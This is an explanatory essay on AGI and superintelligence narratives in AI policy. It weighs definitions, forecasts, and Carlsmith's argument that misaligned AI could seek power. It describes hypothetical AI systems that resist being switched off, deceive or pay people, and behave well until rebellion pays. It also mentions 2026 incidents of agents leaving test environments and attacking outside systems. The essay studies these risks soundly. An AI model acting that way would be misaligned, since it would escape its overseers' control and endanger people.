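# Stories of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in AI policy, and the charge that they rest on speculation

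## What the terms mean and where the stories came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. For decades both ideas were confined to a small group of researchers and to science fiction, but in the 2020s they entered politics. Technology companies raise money by promising to build such machines, campaigners warn that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and governments have to decide how seriously to take these promises and warnings.

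Many critics say the whole discussion rests on speculation. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of the genre, defines speculation as "conceptualizing beyond the factual". By that definition, anyone who plans for the future speculates, including an engineer who sizes a dam for a flood that has not yet happened. Calling a claim speculative therefore counts against it only once it is clear how far the claim goes beyond observation and how well its author reasons from one to the other.

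### Rival definitions

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military automation and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term around 2002. He and some fellow researchers needed a book title that would distinguish their ambition from the chess programs and spam filters that then counted as AI. They could leave a test for general intelligence until later because no machine was close to achieving it.

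People who use the term AGI today measure different things. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites this as one of many definitions that suit their writers' financial interests. To test whether machines meet OpenAI's definition, someone would have to decide which work counts, including whether plumbing and nursing do, and then find out whether machines do that work better than humans in actual workplaces, neither of which a laboratory score can settle.

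*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The researchers took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of mental testing, and gave each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. Its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has newly learned. The researchers chose to weight the abilities equally, so a machine with no lasting memory could still reach 90%. They also warn that the score does not directly predict automation, so a system could reach 100% and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

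The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how well it performs. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use problems that are new to the machine and easy for people. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, cautions that even saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

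Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition that counts task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric definition or Chollet's, and it could not be judged under the economic one without evidence that machines actually replace workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date. But newer models will not remove the disagreement, because the definitions measure different quantities.

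For several years, an "AGI clause" in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest shareholder, meant that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which the two firms measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, a test far removed from cognition. In late October, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Six months later the companies scrapped the clause, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The firms had billions of dollars at stake and good lawyers to define the term, but they evidently preferred to do without it.

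The gap is clearest when someone announces that AGI is here. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and said that no generally accepted test exists. In an earlier podcast Huang had used a modest standard for AGI, which an AI agent could meet by creating a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

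People who deny that AGI has arrived need a definition of it as much as people who announce it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that enthusiasts have weakened a standard that originally required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google for the opposite view, that AGI arrived when machines mastered language, because a language model can do things that nobody directly trained it to do.

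Superintelligence concerns the level of ability, which is separate from its breadth. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman and narrow, whereas the first large language models were general and barely articulate. In everyday use the two ideas have fused, and many people who talk of AGI now mean superintelligence. That matters for policy. Evidence that a system is versatile does not show that it will soon outgrow its makers, and a shared label makes the mistake easy. A test for superintelligence is also further off, since examiners can compare a would-be AGI with people but have no example of a superintelligence to compare anything with. (The capitalised "Super Intelligence" that the US executive branch adopted in September 2026 is its name for AI in general.)

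### From Good's paper to the United Nations

The idea that machine intelligence might escape its makers' control is older than the term AGI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify the American historian Henry Adams as a forerunner. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

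I. J. Good, a mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, gave the idea its modern form in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; the usual term now is recursive self-improvement. He had no way to check the argument's two premises: that such a machine is possible, and that each round of improvement does not make the next so much harder that the process stalls.

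Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, described Good's intelligence explosion as a historical event, the technological singularity, that would end human affairs as we know them. In 1983 he wrote that the technical route to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three mechanisms: the constant acceleration of technology, the intelligence explosion, and competition, since nobody would want a rival to build such a machine first. The competition argument is about people and states and doesn't depend on any particular theory of computing. People still use it today when they talk about an AI race.

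In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in the mid-2040s. He based the date on exponential progress in technology as a whole. He conceded that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-curve, but argued that each new one starts a steeper curve on top of the last. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, objected that everything under competitive pressure meets natural limits, and that Kurzweil had mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answered that they disagreed only about when the curve would flatten. A rising S-curve looks much like an exponential, so it isn't possible to tell from the data so far who is right.

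In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys of experts, rather than Kurzweil's curves, to argue that human-level machine intelligence would probably come by mid-century, with superintelligence perhaps soon after. He concentrated on how such a machine might emerge and behave. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk endorsed the book. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the survey respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and that only 31% of the people approached for the more recent survey replied. They suspect that Kurzweil's assumptions were being repeated as expert opinion, but they offer no evidence of what the respondents had read or believed. The sampling problem is real, and Bostrom and his co-author on the surveys acknowledged it.

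Mainstream politicians took up the idea in 2023, when several open letters about AI appeared. In late May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded with proposals for the global governance of AI. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked.

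### Frames, agendas and imaginaries

Guterres's reply is an example of framing, a concept from the study of politics and the media. To frame an issue is to present it in a way that emphasises a particular problem, its causes and its remedies. Guterres spoke of a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war", which suggests international control as the remedy, as with atomic energy. Someone who presents the same software as a matter of biased hiring will think of equality law and labour inspectors, without disputing the technical facts.

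Agenda-setting is influence over which issues get attention, not over what anyone decides about them. The evidence for it is stronger here than usual, because Guterres said he was responding to the developers' alarm. It is harder to say how much the statement added, because ChatGPT had been available for half a year and officials would have been talking about AI anyway.

A sociotechnical imaginary works more slowly. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology, introduced the term in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Jasanoff later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes this definition and summarises an AI example. Bareis and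 Katzenbach read policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive, and therefore as needing state leadership. The vision then tends to become entrenched, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. Jasanoff's definition refers to *desirable* futures, so a story about extinction does not strictly fit it, but Oldenburg and Papyshev extend the term to cover visions of risk.

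### Four steps from fact to conjecture

A frame or an imaginary can contain both true and false claims, so it helps to grade each claim by what supports it. Four grades cover most cases. The example of a conjecture below comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for a global "off switch" for superintelligence development.

| Step | What the claim rests on | Sample claim | Where to find it |
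|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | A measurement or a record | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up | AGI Society |
| Measured trend | A series of measurements over time | For decades the capacity of microchips grew exponentially (Moore's Law) | Fisher and Severini |
| Extrapolation | A trend, and the assumption that it continues | The singularity will come in the mid-2040s | Kurzweil, in Fisher and Severini |
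| Conjecture | Reasoning about something nobody has observed | A misaligned superintelligence will be motivated to wipe out humanity | MIRI, in Oldenburg and Papyshev |

The steps rank claims by how well they are supported, not by whether they are true or important. A careful conjecture can deserve more attention than a trivial fact. Some claims are also hard to place on a single step. Astra's 62.7% is an observed fact only for the set-up that produced it, since another set-up gave 99.9%. The rise from 27% to 57% in the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues looks like a trend, but any number of curves can be drawn through two data points. Kurzweil's date combines a measured trend in hardware with the conjecture that faster chips lead to a merger of minds.

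Extrapolations have been both too high and too low. Adams expected infinity by 2025. In 2005 Modis, the sceptic, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, though he called the figure notional. The share in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

Promises and criticisms belong on the same scale as warnings. The investor Marc Andreessen writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", which is a conjecture about all material problems, including future ones. Critics of the industry start from documented cases of discrimination, which are observed facts, but they extrapolate, perhaps correctly, when they add that AI will keep entrenching inequality unless power changes hands.

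### Three families of stories

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three groups. The first, which includes MIRI, puts existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second group, accelerationists such as Andreessen, hold that developers should advance AI as fast as possible with little regulation. The third group, critical AI scholars, criticize the industry and reject AGI as a guide to policy. They put first corporate power and present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers.

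Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto-style text for each group: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They examined each text on the same four dimensions: the vision of the future, the social order and its values, the role of science and technology, and the room left for human choice.

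MIRI foresees a machine that pursues its own goals at humanity's expense, and it complains that the laboratories do not take the danger seriously. Andreessen foresees unlimited growth and celebrates the self-improving technology that MIRI fears. He treats entrepreneurs as heroes and regulators as an obstacle. DAIR's researchers want technology that serves marginalised communities, and they insist on the right not to build a harmful system even when it is technically feasible. They also want to pay research participants, since they regard participation as labour. The three also disagree about who should act. MIRI wants governments to coordinate worldwide, Andreessen favours free markets, and DAIR wants communities to organise from below.

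Oldenburg and Papyshev find a shared determinism despite these differences. Each group presents the course of AI as fixed unless the world adopts that group's remedy. They argue that this narrows the range of policies that seem worth considering. Existential-risk advocates push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile. These groups overlook the middle ground of trial programmes, monitoring and revision, which Oldenburg and Papyshev favour.

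The observation is useful, but "determinism" is a strong word for it. The claim that disaster will follow unless we act is conditional, and people who make it usually believe that action can work. MIRI would have no reason to propose an off switch if it thought the outcome was settled. The reading fits DAIR least well. DAIR's text is about how an institute should conduct research and, by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, treats AI as something people can reshape or refuse.

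The choice of texts also limits the result. One document cannot represent a movement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. People write manifestos to press a single solution, so a comparison of three manifestos was likely to find three narrow sets of options. Policy submissions might look different. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study in which Bakiner found multiple and often conflicting visions in 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act.

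They also do not measure any narrowing among policymakers. They write that the stories "have the potential" to enter policy in this way and point to similar assumptions in the policies of the European Union, the United States, China and others, but say they do not know whether the ideas get there through lobbying, the media or some other channel. A law may resemble a manifesto because the manifesto influenced it or because both drew on a common source. On the four-step scale, the differences between the three texts are close to observed fact, while the effect on governments is still conjecture.

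The three families also leave some people out. Fisher and Severini instead divide the debate by whether AI will transform society at all, which puts MIRI and Andreessen on the same side. On the other side are sceptics such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately looks no more than ten years ahead and expects far smaller effects than most forecasters do. Like critical scholars, Acemoglu warns against the "AI hype", but much of his argument is about productivity, including which tasks AI can learn from the available data and how much output would rise if it did.

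## How a forecast of catastrophe is built and where its evidence stops

MIRI's claim that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity is the conclusion of a longer argument. In that argument, AI systems keep getting more capable until they can do AI research themselves, which sets off Good's intelligence explosion. The resulting systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and by then people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Bostrom worked out much of the later part in *Superintelligence*. Two 2025 publications brought the whole argument to a wide audience.

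*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, bases its forecast mostly on an argument about goals. Developers let an automatic process adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI system's answers score well, rather than writing the rules it follows. They cannot tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at, if anything. Many different aims could produce the same good scores in training but lead to different behavior later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with strange aims would seek resources and people would be in the way, even if it didn't hate anyone. They don't claim to know how it would win, just as someone playing the best chess program can expect to lose without knowing which move will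 beat them.

The other is a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which tells the story of the next few years in dated episodes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which produced it. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by the co-author Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, AI agents take over the programming at a leading company in 2027 and speed up its research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The story has two endings. In one, the company races a Chinese rival and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and keeps control. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't present the dates as certain, but they call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

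The two works could turn out wrong in different ways. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, but they give no date. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, dates its events but leaves the outcome open, so a year of slow AI progress would be evidence against that scenario but not against the book's claim.

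### How far the evidence reaches

The claim that capabilities keep growing has the best support. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because the current tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

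METR's January table showed the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the recent values by up to a fifth, and later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The trend has been measured only up to tasks of roughly two working days, or 16 hours. Beyond that it is extrapolated, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. A working month is about ten times 16 hours, so a month-long horizon, at which a model would still fail half of month-long tasks, is a little over three doublings away. That would take about thirteen months at four months per doubling, or nearly two years at the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

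Developers' own records suggest that AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Both companies have products to sell, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%.

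An intelligence explosion requires more than this, because each gain in speed has to lead to a further one. In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. This is compatible with the 26%, because if a quarter of a job took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only about a third faster. Half the work would have to take no time for the pace to double, and nine tenths would have to for a tenfold gain. So the feedback loop may already exist but be weak, and it could strengthen quickly once AI removes the last human bottlenecks. Anthropic's finding is evidence against the claim that the explosion has begun, but whether it will begin is still conjecture.

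The evidence on unintended goals is mixed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) describes the worry that machine learning searches for systems that do well by some measurable standard, while the people who run the search neither control nor understand the objectives of the systems they find. Everyday failures fit that description. For example, developers want accurate chatbots but reward them partly for answers that people like, and end up with chatbots that flatter users.

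Flattery is weak evidence that an AI system has misaligned goals and no evidence that it seeks power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates the claims on which Carlsmith's argument depends at this point. Some systems have to be aware that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Some have to develop goals at odds with human ones, and some of the systems with such goals have to seek power to achieve them. Stronger evidence came in 2026, when AI agents left their test environments and attacked outside systems, though people disagree about what those incidents show.

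Carlsmith expects power-seeking because power helps with almost any plan. A system pursuing a goal will do better if it has more money and computing capacity and nobody can switch it off. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't spread on purpose. A capable agent with the wrong objective would work against the people trying to contain it.

Nobody has observed a contest between people and a machine that plans better than they do, so the claim that people would lose is conjecture. Carlsmith doesn't think defeat is inevitable. He can imagine people containing a series of increasingly serious failures, then responding with recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. He points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have refrained from cloning people. He also describes how correction could fail. If safety measures are expensive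 or reduce performance, careful developers may lose out to careless ones, and a system with long-range goals may behave well for years after its release because rebelling wouldn't yet serve those goals. Above all, capabilities might rise too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures. That danger is much greater if AI speeds up AI research, so anyone who revises their view of the intelligence explosion should also revise their view of whether people could regain control.

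### Six guesses multiplied together

Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems with three abilities. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would affect those plans. In the table below, "such systems" means systems with all three abilities.

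Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, about the same premises. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The numbers in the high and low columns are invented to test how the total changes with different guesses.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Invented, high | Invented, low |
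|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 60% | 20% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 80% | 40% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
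| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **20%** | **0.35%** |

Every number in the invented columns is within 25 percentage points of Carlsmith's, and a sensible person could defend any of them. Yet the high column gives a risk nearly sixty times that of the low one, because small disagreements about each premise multiply. Someone who gives a 5% probability of doom has therefore told the audience very little until they explain which premises they doubt.

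Carlsmith found much the same when he varied his own inputs. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022, a year after he released the report, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The doubling is well inside the range he had already reported. The note gives no new figures for the six premises, so readers cannot tell what changed his mind.

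The individual premises are more useful than the total. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three. Multiplying the probabilities as far as a trillion-dollar disaster gives about 14% with his numbers and about 10% with theirs, close enough that a government worried about such disasters could act on either. They disagree more about whether such a disaster would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, to which Carlsmith gives a 40% chance and the superforecasters 5%. They also disagree about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith says is largely a question of ethics.

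The superforecasters' estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them for an overall probability, they said 1%. Part of the gap may be statistical, because each figure is a group median, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Splitting the forecast into premises may also push the result down, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, and six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith describes estimates based on them as lower bounds. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six.

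Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith treats the goal as avoiding a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety needs many things to go right, multiplying their probabilities will give a small chance of safety, just as multiplying the probabilities in Carlsmith's list gives a small chance of catastrophe. The choice of what to list therefore biases the answer before anyone assigns a probability.

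### Should governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. They consider how a forecaster could justify such a number to someone who doubts it. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. The usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, so they are left with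 personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to change one another's minds over several months. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds. However, one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, says their group hardly argued at all, so the result is weaker evidence of considered disagreement than it appears.

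Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster can treat one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks and still keep an excellent record, so a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster on rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. They differ only on the roughly one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to mark forecasts, the better forecaster's average advantage is on the order of 0.01², or one ten-thousandth. The scores of individual forecasts vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, so telling the two forecasters apart with confidence takes on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a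 trillion.

They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Carlsmith has the same worry about himself, since his friends and colleagues are "heavily" selected for concern about AI. Temperament may matter too. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributed his fears partly to being "mildly depressed". Officials may not know what to do with the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

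Most of this criticism is right, but it also applies to low estimates. If no track record can distinguish 1% from one in a million, nobody has shown that the risk is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that forecasts might be too low, but they set that possibility aside because they think the people who want to restrict AI development should carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle about liberty, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. They also write that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. As one reader of the essay replied, that is a confident claim about a quantity they have just said nobody can estimate.

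Another reader pointed out that forecasts of AI catastrophe, however accurate, lack the baseline that asteroid forecasts have. When astronomers state the risk from an asteroid, they assume that nobody will try to deflect it, so the number measures how much there is to gain from trying. AI developers make their systems more controllable as part of making them sell, so any forecast has to assume something about how hard they will work at it and how governments will react. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may be assuming quite different responses.

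Carlsmith makes a modest case for using numbers. He thinks a rough figure is more informative than a phrase like "significant risk" and makes it easier to find where people disagree, as it did with the superforecasters. He also argues that people's actions are bets on the future, whether or not they write down a probability. These arguments support publishing the six numbers with reasons attached, but give much less support to quoting the overall figure in a parliamentary debate.

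Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because the outcomes are known soon enough to test the forecaster. These forecasts still depend on how the milestone is defined. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought too weak a test to mean much for policy.

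Sceptics also rely on surveys. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The headline goes further than this result, because the question was whether a particular method would work, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher could expect AGI within five years and still think it will take a new idea. And if governments should disregard averages of researchers' opinions about doom, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, they should also disregard averages that suit the sceptics.

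### Three alleged fallacies

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the argument for catastrophe fails before anyone estimates a probability. He argues this in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. In the subtitle, he describes AGI as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He had made the article's three main objections a year and a half earlier in a white paper, which the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises. He says that people who fear AGI wrongly suppose that a machine can have general intelligence like a person's, attribute human goals and a wish for self-preservation to machines, and overrate the power that superior calculation would bring.

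The objection to general intelligence works against careless uses of the term AGI, and Mueller finds much to criticize in its muddled definitions. The objection has little force against Carlsmith, whose argument never uses the concept of general intelligence. It requires only that AI systems outperform people at some tasks that bring power. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, but notes that houses do too, and a mansion can still be better than a shack.

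The usual reply to the charge about human-like motives is that the argument doesn't depend on them. Carlsmith notes that a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it grew more intelligent, and its play can be explained without imagining that it desires defeat. In the same way, a planning system might prevent people from switching it off because it can't finish its task once it is off. This answers the charge of sentimentality, but it doesn't show that real AI systems are planners with stable objectives, and Mueller has a point there. Carlsmith concedes that useful AI might turn out to consist of specialised parts that do not add up to an agent. This possibility accounts for most of the 20% probability he gives to his premise about incentives being false.

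Mueller's strongest objection is his doubt about the power of calculation. A brilliant plan for a new weapon still needs laboratories, workers and time. Carlsmith agrees that some kinds of science require all of these, but he lists ways around the obstacle. A system could pay people or deceive them, and it could make copies of itself that coordinate better than any human organisation. The list shows that a machine could turn intelligence into power, but informed people disagree widely about how easily it could do so, as the gap between the superforecasters' 5% and Carlsmith's 40% shows.

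At least two of the three "fallacies" Mueller identifies are therefore premises about agency and power that may be false, rather than mistakes in reasoning. A mistake in reasoning would remove a step from the argument altogether, but Carlsmith had already given each of these premises a probability well short of certainty.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) relies more on evidence than on logic. He examined the chain of reasoning in *AI 2027* and in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and concluded that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment. In his view, talk of extinction distracts from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He finished the paper on 30 November 2025, and almost a year later some of his claims can be checked.

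His central claim, that no AI system has improved itself in a sustained loop without people, still stands, and Anthropic's report on its own pace fits it. But he draws too much from it when he argues that the sixty years without an explosion since Good's paper should make people more sceptical that catastrophe is near. Good's explosion begins only when machines can do the work of AI researchers, and for most of those sixty years they could barely hold a conversation. Believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion in that time, so its absence does little to show which side is right. The coming years, in which AI does a growing share of the research, will be a much better test.

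Later evidence has weakened other claims by El Louadi. He wrote that human researchers had conceived, specified and implemented every major advance, and he quoted a review's claim that people control the process "at every stage". People still set the priorities at OpenAI and supervise the work at Anthropic, but if Claude really leads a quarter of that work, there is no longer a sharp line between human inventors and passive tools. He also wrote that progress was not accelerating. Epoch AI, a research group whose data he used, estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best scores on its index of capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Acceleration doesn't prove self-improvement, since money and new training methods could also explain it, but he had offered the lack of acceleration as evidence against self-improvement.

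One of El Louadi's charts has a line labelled as the observed trajectory, but he calculated it from the growth in computing power rather than from the measured performance of models. The formula he used makes predictions improve smoothly as computing power grows, so the line could never have shown a sudden jump. A second chart compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and he reads this as diminishing returns. But the best models were already close to the maximum score of 100%, so their gains would have shrunk whether or not progress was slowing.

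El Louadi is also less strict about evidence when it supports his argument. He sorts risks into observable and speculative ones and lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as observable, although the figure is a prediction of jobs that could be lost. He gives no source for his claim that catastrophic failure rates have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year". He treats lagging revenue as a sign of a bubble, but one of the people who graded *AI 2027* reported in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. There could still be a bubble, because share prices can rise faster than even fast-growing revenue.

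### How the forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues included many dated, measurable predictions in their scenario and later graded them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, twelve months of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen. The advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expect slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further unless AI's own research compensates.

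*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecast, and the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. The version on the forum LessWrong reports that averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. It leads with the less flattering figures. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project also admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because it wrote the scenario before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. This error matters more than an ordinary miss because the speed-up of research drives everything that happens later in the scenario.

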